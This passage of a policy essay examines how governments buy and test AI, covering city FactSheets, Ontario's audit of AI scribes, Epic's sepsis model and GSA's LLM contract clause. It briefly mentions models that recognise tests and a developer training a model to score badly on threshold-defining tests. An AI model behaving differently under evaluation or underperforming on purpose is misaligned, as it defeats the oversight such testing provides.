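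Many products also run on another company's model. A vendor that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 can't list the training data because OpenAI hasn't disclosed it. But the vendor can still test its own product, so reliance on another company's model explains the poor answers on training data better than it explains the missing test results.

Most of the vendors interviewed said they would welcome more rigorous evaluation, which could set them apart from competitors. But few gave detailed answers on the FactSheet, even though that would have been a first step. Detailed answers took work and carried some risk, and vendors had little reason to expect a sale in return.

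### How cities buy AI

Buyers' habits help explain why the reward was so small. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024. In a formal purchase, a city publishes its requirements, scores the vendors' proposals, watches demonstrations and negotiates a contract. Officials can ask for a FactSheet in the published requirements and make the vendor's promises in it binding in the contract.

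Johnson and colleagues concluded from interviews, rather than a count of purchases, that most AI reaches cities in other ways. Employees can buy cheap subscriptions with a government purchasing card, use free tools, accept donated software, or "piggyback" on a contract another government has already negotiated. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. Cities set their spending thresholds assuming that cheap purchases carry little risk, but a free transcription tool can send residents' private information to its vendor. AI also arrives in updates to software that a city already depends on, and several employees struggled to switch it off.

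Small governments have even less control. *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did* (Silva, Schwanke and Ruff, 2026) surveyed a small, self-selected sample of 35 people, mostly senior staff of Pennsylvania townships and boroughs. Two thirds used generative AI for work at least monthly, and more than a quarter used personal, free accounts. Most had no policy on generative AI. Staff who simply open ChatGPT in a browser will not ask OpenAI for a FactSheet.

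Cities that did ask for information often could not use it. A privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked vendors for their R-squared, a measure of how closely a model's predictions fit the data, but did not know what value would be good enough. Some vendors refused to complete the form, citing intellectual property, and others would not break down accuracy by demographic group.

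The outcome depended on whether a city's reviewers had the authority to reject a purchase. One city required a review of every AI purchase and did not accept "proprietary" as an answer to basic questions about performance. When a vendor gave that answer, the city's IT director turned the product down. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendors had failed to meet the city's standards.

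Some cities tested products themselves. The vendor of one city's gunshot detection system supplied neither performance results nor advice on how to measure performance, so the staff devised their own metrics. Four of the 19 interviewees had evaluated products this way, while seven thought monitoring and audits were the vendor's job.

State governments are larger but do not seem much better prepared. State AI leadership roles often lack staff, money and authority, according to StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate and only 5.3% dealt with transparency.

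### Why buyers did not assume the worst

The disclosure model, in which buyers assume the worst of silent vendors, works only if vendors can prove what they disclose, but a FactSheet contains only the vendor's own claims. A company whose chatbot is right 70% of the time can write "high accuracy" as easily as one whose chatbot is right 95% of the time. A careful vendor therefore gains little by writing more, and a sceptical buyer has little reason to prefer a more detailed FactSheet.

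A buyer could not tell why a vendor had left the training data field blank. The vendor might have been hiding a flaw, or it might have had an innocent reason, such as following legal advice or using a model from OpenAI.

The earlier example of ranking software, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 100, can show how much difference this makes. When evaluation cost 10 per licence and every buyer read the results, 80% of vendors sought it. Now suppose that half of all vendors, good and bad alike, are unable to disclose anything, and that buyers cannot tell them from the rest. Out of every 100 vendors, 50 are silent because they have no choice, with an average quality of 50. Another t/2 are silent because their quality is below the threshold t, and theirs averages t/2. Buyers pay the average quality of the whole silent group, so at the threshold

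t − 10 = (50 × 50 + t/2 × t/2) / (50 + t/2), which gives t ≈ 52.

An unevaluated product now sells for about 42 instead of 10. Only 48% of the vendors that are free to disclose do so, or 24% of all vendors. Buyers in this example are fully rational, but they don't assume the worst when a vendor discloses nothing, because many of those vendors' products are good. Cities could make nondisclosure more damaging to vendors by asking for information that any vendor can supply, such as an error rate on test cases that the city provides.

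Real buyers were also less attentive than the ones in the example. Some did not know which questions to ask, and one team bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor that it might give false information. Buyers who did distrust a vendor could punish it only if they could refuse the purchase.

### Badges, preferred listing and faster contracts

Kuehnert and colleagues asked interviewees what would make the FactSheet more worthwhile for vendors, and suggested certificates or badges, a better position in the coalition's marketplace, and faster contract processing. They also described a tiered scheme in which better FactSheets would earn higher badges with larger benefits. The published findings do not report how interviewees responded to these ideas, so we don't know whether any of them would have persuaded vendors to disclose more.

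A preferred listing might be worth about $15,000 per bid to a vendor. This rough estimate assumes a contract of $1 million, which the Federation of American Scientists gives as the median value of a state AI contract, based on a 2023 dataset. It also assumes that the vendor keeps 30% of that after its costs and that the listing raises its chance of winning each contract by five percentage points. At $15,000 per bid, the listing would easily cover the cost of a few days spent on a form, but the vendor would need four such bids to recover the cost of a $60,000 outside evaluation. City contracts may be smaller, which would raise the number of bids needed.

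Few vendors would pay for the evaluation if they could earn the listing with a well-written form. Car buyers can rely on a crash-test badge because the institute crashes the car itself, but a badge for a good FactSheet would mainly reward the vendor's writing. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to base any quality certification on FactSheets alone. Faster contracting also has a drawback if cities save the time by shortening their own review. Cities that buy through formal bidding could instead give test results more weight when they score proposals.

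The Federation of American Scientists proposes making vendor fact sheets a condition of winning or renewing a state contract. Every buyer would then have the same power to refuse as the IT director. On its own, the requirement would produce more completed forms but not necessarily better ones, since a vendor can meet it with a sentence about internal testing. It also would not cover free tools or employees' personal accounts.

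### The form as the start of a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the FactSheet works best as the start of a longer conversation. One vendor wrote that outcomes "totally depend on the use case". This answer is useless for comparing products, but a city could reply by describing its own use and asking for results on it. An agency employee recalled a vendor that gave an honest but imperfect answer because it trusted the agency not to hold it against them. In techbetter's *New research*, Ravit Dotan, one of the researchers, advises agencies to judge a form by whether it can start such a conversation.

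This is a sensible way to use the existing forms, and a vendor may show one trusted customer a test result that it would never publish. But what the vendor tells San José in a meeting does not help a county in Ohio, which has to begin its own conversation. The approach also favours cities with enough staff to ask good follow-up questions and enough business to make the vendor want to answer. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend combining the form with independent audits, pilots or other tests rather than relying on conversation alone.

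Governments can also share their own assessments. In July 2026 the technology services firm CAI (2026) announced a platform on which New York's counties pool their assessments of AI tools. Users from 32 of the state's 62 counties had joined and had completed 20 assessments using a common scoring framework. If each of those 32 counties assessed 20 tools alone, they would need 640 assessments. The assessors do not work for the vendors, and a vendor cannot keep a bad result out of the pool by leaving a field blank. How useful the results are depends on how thoroughly county IT staff can test a product. The figures for users and completed assessments come from a press release by CAI, which runs the platform.

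## Medical AI bought without adequate testing: Ontario's note-takers and a sepsis predictor

The Canadian province of Ontario has gone further than New York's counties by having one public agency test medical software for every doctor in the province. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, tested AI scribes, which listen to a conversation between doctor and patient and write the clinical note. In April 2025 it put 20 vendors on an approved list. All 20 had made errors in the agency's test, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026).

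Doctors may also buy scribes that are not on the list, so how much a listing helps a vendor depends on what doctors think it means. They had reason to give it a lot of weight. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *AI scribe Vendor of Record (VOR) program created for Ontario doctors* (2025), the chief medical officer of OntarioMD, which helps doctors adopt digital tools, called the list "a curated selection" with criteria that included accuracy. Supply Ontario's *Ontario AI Scribe Program* (2026) offered clinicians a "safe, secure, and vetted tool".

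### Two simulated consultations

Supply Ontario sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The bidders ran them through their products and sent back the notes, with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health, a provincial agency, then checked the notes.

Nine of the 20 approved scribes invented content. The invented content included therapy referrals and blood test orders that nobody in the recording had mentioned, and the statement "no masses found" where nobody had discussed masses. Twelve scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two consultations, and six of those missed such details in both.

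A test of only two consultations would have missed many occasional errors. A scribe that makes a serious error in one consultation out of five has a 64% chance of getting through two without making any. The errors that turned up in so many products were therefore probably common.

Because no one watched the vendors produce their notes, they could also have run each recording several times and submitted the best note. Suppose half of a scribe's notes contain an error. A vendor that runs each recording once has a 25% chance of submitting clean notes for both recordings, while one that picks the best of five attempts at each has a 94% chance. The auditors raised this as a risk and did not report that anyone had done it. The number of bad notes suggests that few vendors selected theirs with much care. A live demonstration would have ruled out this kind of selection, but Supply Ontario did not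 require one.

### What the points rewarded

The evaluators found the errors, but their findings hardly affected which vendors got onto the list, because accuracy was worth 20 points out of 530.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average score of approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30.0% | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls, including 10 points for bias controls | 130 | 24.5% | 89 |
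| System security | 93 | 17.5% | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 10.0% | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as templates and languages | 47 | 8.9% | 43 |
| Business, including interface, training and price | 28 | 5.3% | 23 |
| Accuracy of notes | 20 | 3.8% | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 100% | 405 |

Presence in Ontario covered the vendor's headquarters, ownership, local partnerships and experience in the province. It was worth eight times as many points as correct notes, though a government may have good reasons to favour local companies. Signing the standard contract without asking for changes was also worth more than twice as many points as accuracy.

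Vendors needed 371 points to get onto the list, with no minimum for any single criterion. A vendor that scored zero on accuracy, security and bias controls could still have reached 407. One with no presence in Ontario but full marks on everything else would have scored exactly 371, so losing one more point would have kept it off the list.

Imagine two bidders that each earn 257 points on the other five criteria, as the average approved vendor did. An out-of-province company earns 90% of the points for accuracy and half of those for presence in Ontario. A local company earns 20% for accuracy and 85% for presence. The two criteria carry 179 points between them, which Supply Ontario could have divided differently:

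| Points for accuracy | Points for presence in Ontario | Accurate out-of-province company | Inaccurate local company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (actual) | 159 (actual) | 355, rejected | 396, approved |
| 106 | 73 | 389, approved | 340, rejected |
| 159 | 20 | 410, approved | 306, rejected |

The accurate company ties with the other when accuracy is worth about 60 points, or 11% of the total. Supply Ontario could therefore have kept a large preference for local companies and still ranked the accurate company higher.

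The Auditor General of Ontario recommended giving more weight to accuracy, security, privacy and bias. Supply Ontario refused, saying that bidders also had to meet mandatory requirements before scoring began. But vendors passed that stage by attesting that they complied, so it did little to distinguish accurate scribes from inaccurate ones.

Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future. A minimum of 10 out of 20 for accuracy would keep the inaccurate local company off the list, but it would not let the accurate company on. It would also give vendors no reason to improve beyond 10. The average approved vendor could have gained at most 8 points by making its notes perfect, compared with 23 by strengthening its presence in Ontario.

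Vendors with better scribes gained little from the test after approval either. All 20 joined the same list, and the audit reports how many scribes made each kind of error without naming them. A doctor who reads it learns that 11 scribes invented nothing in the test but not which 11, so she can't use the result to choose one. This is Akerlof's problem again, although here an evaluator had already collected the information that would have solved it.

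### Claims that nobody checked

Supply Ontario tested accuracy, but for security and bias it relied mostly on vendors' own statements, as cities do when they accept a FactSheet. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors submitted none of the outside security reports or certificates that the tender listed, and five submitted no assessments of security threats and privacy risks. All of them declared that they had the necessary documents. The tender let bidders give a later date for supplying documents, which may explain some of the gaps. But Supply Ontario tells doctors on its page for buyers, *Tender-20123*, that vendors "were required to provide at least one" recognised security certification.

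When a vendor did send a security report, evaluators checked whether it had arrived on time and whether it noted any exceptions, but not whether it covered risks specific to AI. They also took the vendors' word that patients' data stayed in Canada.

Scribes may work less well for patients or doctors with some accents. This is easy to test by having people with different accents read the same script. Supply Ontario asked vendors to describe how they controlled bias but did not ask for test results. It has agreed to require test results in future.

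Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two doctors who use scribes and study health technology, consider this reliance on vendors' statements a more important finding than the invented content. They point out in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that Supply Ontario had assured physicians that approved products met provincial requirements. It is also risky to rely on a vendor's statements without knowing how truthful the vendor is. *Medical transcription tool approved by Ontario linked to AI-generated news website* (Vescera, June 2026) reported that one approved vendor's website carried testimonials from doctors who appeared not to exist.

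### The version that doctors use now

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors had occurred only while officials were reviewing the scribes, not while doctors were using them, CJME reported. That is true of the notes in the audit, but the province then approved the products that had generated them. Shelley Spence, the Auditor General, said that her doctor had recently used a scribe during her visit and that she had asked the doctor to check the transcript.

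About 5,000 Ontario physicians use AI scribes, and officials have had no reports of patient harm, according to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*. This is only mildly reassuring, because a wrong drug in a note might not hurt anyone until another doctor relies on it months later, and that doctor may never find out that an AI scribe wrote the note.

Physicians also have a duty to review the notes, and they presumably catch many errors. In *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026), a geriatrician says his scribe wrote that a patient who had two alcoholic drinks a week did not drink. He corrected the error at once. The approved scribes did not have to make doctors confirm that they had read a note, so nobody knows how many notes go into patients' records unread. Supply Ontario has promised only to look into whether future contracts could require confirmation.

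The best objection to the audit is that it describes old software. Will Falk, a consultant who has written a report on AI in Canadian healthcare, said in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) that the errors came from 2024 systems and that better generations had since appeared. He is probably right that the systems have improved, but this also means that Supply Ontario's approval is based on a test of products that many vendors have since replaced. A vendor whose scribe no longer invents blood tests has no public result to prove it to doctors.

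Supply Ontario had an obvious chance to retest existing vendors when it reopened the list in January 2026, but it accepted applications only from new ones (Supply Ontario, 2026). The list has since grown to 29 vendors. The agency now requires annual security reports from vendors under contract, but these reports do not measure whether the notes are accurate.

A sound retest needs new recordings, because the original vendors already know the first two, and an account through which the agency can run each vendor's current product itself. This would be inexpensive. If clinicians spent 15 minutes checking each note, they would need about 73 hours to check ten notes from each of 29 vendors. Vendors would also have to announce major updates so that the agency knew when to repeat the test.

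England has stricter rules. In April 2025 its National Health Service told hospitals and clinicians to use only scribes registered as medical devices, and it requires vendors to meet clinical standards for accuracy.

### A sepsis predictor in hundreds of hospitals

American hospitals had already adopted a tool for predicting sepsis before outsiders had tested it properly. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that health systems commonly adopt such tools without checking them on their own patients.

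A common measure of such a model is its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. Epic reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 from studies at three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

In 2021 Wong and a different group of colleagues published an external validation, a test on patients other than those the developer had used. They compared the model's scores with which patients went on to develop sepsis. The AUC was only 0.63, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. The model caught 33% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. For every 100 patients with sepsis, it would have missed 67 and raised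 about 240 false alarms.

Later work broadly confirmed this result. The meta-analysis of three studies, covering 922,754 patients, found an AUC of 0.65. But *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results varied widely between hospitals, from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic's own figures could therefore have been accurate for the three sites it chose but misleading for other hospitals.

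The model used antibiotics as a predictor, which was likely one of its weaknesses. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert that follows the prescription adds little.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed several of these criticisms and let each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. Epic told the researchers in an online meeting that the new version's AUC was between 0.83 and 0.86. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, after each had put it into use. They found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, so this time Epic's claim held up. The old version, which the hospitals kept running in the background on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84 and did worse than the new one at every site.

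The new model still raises many false alarms. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using the scores at that point. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at one site.

Local tuning probably helps patients, but it gives each hospital a slightly different model. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia had to set it at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or flood its nurses with alerts. Each hospital therefore has to run its own test and repeat it after each retuning.

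Hospitals can test the model with their own records because they learn what happened to the patients it did not flag, whereas an employer does not learn how rejected applicants would have performed. The hospitals that installed the first version had the means to carry out a test but did not have one.

Outside evaluation seems to have helped improve the product, but it did much less to remove the old version from use. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Some of those still using the first version may have had good local results, and replacing a model takes staff time. But a vendor has less reason to fear a bad result if so many customers still use the product four years after the result is published.

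### The cost of waiting

Testing takes time, and doctors who wait for a scribe lose its benefits in the meantime. Glauser cites a study at five American medical centres in which scribes cut documentation by 16 minutes for every eight hours of patient care. In another, of 263 physicians, the share reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. Crawford said that Ontario's doctors save five to seven hours a week. At the rate found in the first study, a doctor with 40 hours of patient care a week would save only 80 minutes.

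At that lower figure, 5,000 doctors would lose about 53,000 hours to an eight-week delay. Whether this is too much depends on how many errors the delay prevents. Suppose each doctor uses a scribe for 100 notes a week, and one note in 500 has a serious error that the doctor misses and would not have made alone. That comes to 1,000 errors a week across the province, or 156,000 over a three-year contract. If eight weeks of testing led doctors to scribes with half as many errors, the total would fall to 74,000. Doctors would lose about 40 minutes for each error avoided, which is well worth it if the error is a wrong drug.

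If the test takes just as long but cuts the error rate by only 5%, because accuracy hardly counts in the scoring, each error avoided means about three and a half hours lost. More than half of those errors are avoided only because the scribes aren't in use during the eight-week wait. The error rates are invented, but the comparison shows why a test that buyers ignore is a poor use of time. It delays good products as long as a serious test would and removes few of the bad ones.

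Doctors may also use AI scribes before any are approved. In September 2024, before Ontario had an approved list, an unapproved transcription tool belonging to a former employee of an Ontario hospital recorded a meeting about patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. Falk warns that restricting official programmes would push clinicians back to unmanaged consumer tools. If half the doctors used such tools during the eight weeks, the delay would prevent fewer errors and add privacy risks. This is a good argument for giving doctors an approved option early, but not for approving every scribe submitted.

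Canada Health Infoway, a national digital health organisation, combined more testing with a quick launch. It offered up to 10,000 primary care clinicians a free scribe for a year, from vendors it had checked through live demonstrations. More than 10,000 providers registered within two weeks, according to the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026). Because a national advisory group set the requirements, the provinces did not each have to repeat the work. In an independent evaluation, about 90% of clinicians found the tool valuable and roughly three quarters reported saving time. These results show that clinicians like scribes, but they are little evidence of how often the notes are wrong.

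Participants in the C.D. Howe Institute's discussion, who included executives from drug and medical technology companies, generally thought that investing too little in health AI was riskier than adopting it more widely, provided that safeguards for accuracy, bias and security keep pace. That position is reasonable for AI scribes, because a province can let doctors start with a few well-tested products and add others as they pass testing, and a doctor can stop using a bad scribe the same day.

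Other medical software is much harder to abandon. Healthy Debate reports that Supply Ontario's next large health purchase is a province-wide medical record system for primary care. Once thousands of clinics have moved their patients' records into it, the province will have little power to make the vendor fix problems found in testing, so the testing has to happen before the province signs the contract.

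## United States federal purchasing: contract terms and government testing

Ontario tested AI scribes once, before approving them, and vendors have since replaced many of the products it tested. The United States government has tried to avoid this problem by writing a continuing right to test into its contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA) buys for other federal agencies and runs catalogues they order from. Since October 2026, its standard terms for large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots and AI agents, have let the government run its own tests on the products it buys. The federal government buys more than any other single customer, so if any buyer can make evaluable design profitable for vendors, it should be able to.

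### How a contract term can change a product

Suppose an agency rents a chatbot that answers questions about disability benefits. The vendor's usual terms forbid benchmarking and let the vendor replace the underlying model at any time. The agency can change these terms by putting its own in the contract.

A right to test lets the agency send the chatbot questions whose answers the agency already knows. This right is more useful when testing is easy. GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contractors to supply tools and interfaces for running the government's benchmarks automatically on the same product that federal staff use. Automation matters because small tests often miss drops in accuracy. If an update cuts the chatbot's accuracy from 95% to 90%, an agency that puts 100 questions to each version will fail to find a statistically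 significant drop about three times in four. With 1,000 questions per version, it will almost always find one.

When contractors give notice of changes, the agency knows when to test again. The first draft also called for contractors to make reasonable efforts to provide a new model alongside the old one for 30 days before a major replacement, or 15 days before a minor one. The agency could then test both models with the same questions and object before its staff had to rely on the new one.

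Records let an evaluator reconstruct what happened in a particular case. If the chatbot tells a claimant that she doesn't qualify, a log of the documents it retrieved may show that it used last year's rules.

The agency also needs its terms to override the vendor's. Otherwise the contract might allow testing while the licence its staff accepted bans it. All three versions of GSA's clause take precedence over the contractor's commercial terms, so a vendor cannot use a DeWitt clause to stop the government from testing. But the first draft did not require the government to publish its results, so a state agency considering the same chatbot might never see them.

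A vendor that has built a testing interface for the government can offer it to a hospital or a bank at little extra cost. Federal terms could therefore make products easier for everyone to evaluate, if vendors choose to share the interface.

### Three versions of one clause

GSA published its first draft of clause 552.239-7001 on 6 March 2026. The draft covered any contract for "AI capabilities" but did not define the phrase. Under the draft, the government could test a system at any time for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chose. The government did not have to disclose its questions or methods, even to a contractor whose system had failed the test.

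After strong criticism from industry, GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that the government could still run unannounced tests with undisclosed benchmarks, but had to reveal them if it cited biased AI as grounds for action against the contractor. It also had to give written notice, and could charge a contractor for removing the system only if the contractor then failed to fix the problem. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the revision also excused contractors from disclosing source code, model weights and trade secrets. The government would therefore have had to do most of its testing with black-box access.

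GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Any for AI capabilities | Those in which an LLM processes government data | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Government may run its own automated tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What the contractor must do about accuracy and bias | Make commercial efforts to keep the system truthful and neutral | Ensure that it is truthful and neutral | Make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |
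| How long the government may suspend use | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time, with no stated limit |
| Contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system | No cap | A cap set for each contract | At most 25% of the affected order |

GSA kept the government's right to test products through both rounds of comment but weakened the standard they have to meet. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that contractors must also tell the government within seven days about a material change that makes the product noticeably more biased, less safe or less accurate.

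The final clause gives the government less access to records than an evaluator would want. When a system reasons, retrieves documents or acts in several steps, the contractor must provide a summary of the recorded steps through a documented programming interface. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* notes that this does not include an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. OpenAI has shown ordinary customers a summary of its models' reasoning since 2024, so the government has not used its buying power to get much more than those customers already receive. The March draft gave the government ownership of the logs that a system produced under the contract, but the final clause excludes logs and metadata from the data the government owns, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

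One provision directly rewards developers for making a model easier to evaluate. Contractors normally have to pass the clause's rules on foreign control down to their suppliers, but not for a "fully open" model, whose developer has published its architecture, weights, code and data. GSA sensibly excludes models with public weights but secret training data, because published training data lets an evaluator check for contamination. But the provision only saves some paperwork, and the leading commercial models fall far short of qualifying.

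The clause's future is less certain than a regulation's. GSA issued it as a class deviation, an exception to its own purchasing rules that stays in effect until the agency withdraws it or writes it into regulation. GSA has promised a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment, but had set no date for it when it issued the clause. New GSA solicitations have had to include the clause since 19 October, and officials can add it to existing contracts. GSA scheduled the change to its main catalogue, the Multiple Award Schedule, for 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A vendor deciding whether to build a permanent testing interface has to consider that the requirement might change again within a year or two.

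### What contractors objected to

Contractors objected to being judged by tests they could not see. The Coalition for Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, called the March proposal a "black box" evaluation system in its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized software companies, argued that contractors would raise their prices to cover the risk of failing an unknown test. It conceded that the government had a good reason to hide specific questions, since companies might otherwise build models to pass them, but asked the government to provide a general description of the tests when the parties sign the contract and promise not to change that description.

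This is a reasonable compromise, and close to what Truong and colleagues recommend, which is to keep the questions secret and make the test's design public. A vendor that knew only that the test covered disability rules in all fifty states could not prepare for it the way eClinicalWorks allegedly prepared for its sixteen codes. The June draft was weaker because the government would have had to reveal any test it used to justify punishing a contractor. It would then have needed a new test, because at least one vendor had seen the old one.

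Small vendors complained that lawyers, logs and notices cost roughly the same whatever the size of the contract. If compliance costs $50,000, it takes up 20% of a $250,000 contract but only 0.5% of a $10 million one. The Association for Competitive Technology added that small companies often lack the legal staff to interpret vague requirements. The liability cap should help them, because a contractor now risks at most $250,000 in removal costs on a $1 million order. If it thinks there is a 2% chance of having to pay the full amount, it can cover the expected loss by adding $5,000 to its price. Without a cap, it could not have worked out what to add. A small company might still hesitate, because a single bad outcome could use up the profit from several orders.

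The hardest objection concerned companies that build on someone else's model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, the same association under a longer name, reported in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors do this. It said the large developers sell on standard terms that they won't negotiate and do not sign statements of compliance for individual contracts. A contractor therefore cannot promise 30 days' notice of a change that it learns about from the developer's release notes, if at all. In its earlier comments, the association had pointed out that a contractor would have to run benchmarks continuously to notice that a routine update had made a model more biased.

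That last complaint also supports the clause, because if contractors cannot tell whether an update has made their own product worse, somebody should be running benchmarks. But the association is right that contractors often cannot get the information, just as vendors filling in the GovAI FactSheet could not describe GPT-4's training data. The association suggested that GSA negotiate terms with the leading developers and keep a list of those that accept. If 200 contractors build on models from five developers, this would take five negotiations instead of 200, and the developers might listen to a customer like GSA.

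GSA responded mainly by changing the text, and said it did not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison. The clause now covers subcontractors only if they handle government data. According to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), contractors must make "best efforts" to vet these subcontractors, and can show this with the subcontractors' own statements and existing certificates. Ontario also accepted vendors' statements, with poor results, but GSA has kept the right to test the product itself. Contractors may still have to answer for models they do not control. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports relief among some commenters on the drafts, as well as worries about how the clause would work in practice.

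The June draft's definition of an LLM developer included parties that test a model. The Association for Competitive Technology warned that this might impose federal contract duties on outside security researchers who had never handled government data, and discourage them from testing unreleased models. GSA removed the definition, and researchers who handle no government data now appear to be outside the clause.

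### Who runs the tests

An agency with no testers can make little use of a right to test. In March 2026, the month of the first draft, GSA partnered with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for evaluating AI models. CAISI's staff work for neither the vendor nor the agency that wants the product, which should make their results easier to trust. They can also develop a test once and use it for many agencies, most of which could not afford their own laboratory.

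The Pentagon has asked industry for a vendor-neutral evaluation harness, which is software that gives different AI systems the same tests, scores their answers, and works equally well with any company's system. Without a common interface, engineers have to connect every product to every test separately, which could mean 600 connections for 30 products and 20 tests. A common interface would reduce that to 50, because each product and each test would need only one connection.

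A common interface could also affect which products agencies buy. For example, an agency might have 80 hours of an engineer's time to compare six chatbots. Five support the interface and take 4 hours each to connect. The sixth uses its own format and takes 60 hours. Connecting all six would use all 80 hours and leave no time to look at the results. The agency would probably drop the sixth chatbot or tell its vendor to do the work. Either way, the vendor has a commercial reason to support the interface, even if no rule requires it.

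But a product that is easy to connect may still be hard to evaluate. It could accept thousands of questions an hour but return only final answers, without sources or a record of its steps. A test harness might also test only the bare model and miss faults in the instructions and databases that the agency has added. The March draft avoided this by giving the government the right to test the system as configured for its own users. Another difficulty is that some models can recognise tests, and a batch of ten thousand neatly formatted questions sent overnight does not look much like claimants' usual enquiries.

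### Voluntary testing and a secret threshold

GSA's clause applies to products the government buys, while Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, sets up voluntary pre-release government testing for models that anyone might use. Officials had talked of something stricter. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said models should be proven safe before release "just like an FDA drug", and GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* predicted that such an order would make testing before deployment a formal requirement in federal purchasing. Unlike a drug company, which cannot sell a new medicine without having it reviewed, an AI developer can decline the testing set up by the order.

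Voluntary testing can still put pressure on developers if customers think less of those who refuse. The order's secret threshold makes that difficult. Suppose developers release 20 models in a year, of which six are above the threshold, and they submit four of those six for testing. Of the 16 untested models, 14 were below the threshold and only two had developers who declined. A bank that knows which four models the government tested, but not where the threshold lies, has little reason to suspect any particular one of the other 16. If the threshold were public, the bank could identify the two models whose developers declined.

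Customers can presumably guess that the most powerful models are above the threshold, so secrecy mainly protects developers whose models are near it. There is also a case for secrecy, because a developer that knew the exact threshold could hold a model just below it or train the model to score badly on the tests that define the threshold. The government could keep the threshold secret and still inform customers by publishing the names of companies that decline a request for testing.

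### Testing for other things

A buyer with the right to test chooses what to test for, and the federal government cares about more than accuracy and safety. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order to stop agencies from buying models that incorporate "ideological biases or social agendas". GSA's March draft therefore required efforts to keep systems free of "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". The June draft removed the example but required systems to be free of such dogmas, regardless of effort. The final clause omits most of this language but still lets the government test for unsolicited ideological content.

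There is no agreed measure of ideological neutrality, and the Association for Competitive Technology feared that the government's methods would change with each administration, or when an official was unhappy with a company. A vendor that doesn't trust the tester might reasonably prefer a product that is hard to test. Political testing could therefore weaken the incentive to make systems easy to evaluate, even for non-political purposes such as checking whether a benefits chatbot gives correct answers.

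The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about permitted uses. The company would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for all lawful purposes. Early in 2026 the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and designated the company a supply chain risk. By April the administration was reconsidering the ban, according to GovWin IQ. None of this depended on how well anyone could evaluate the models, so a company with highly testable models could still have lost the government's business.

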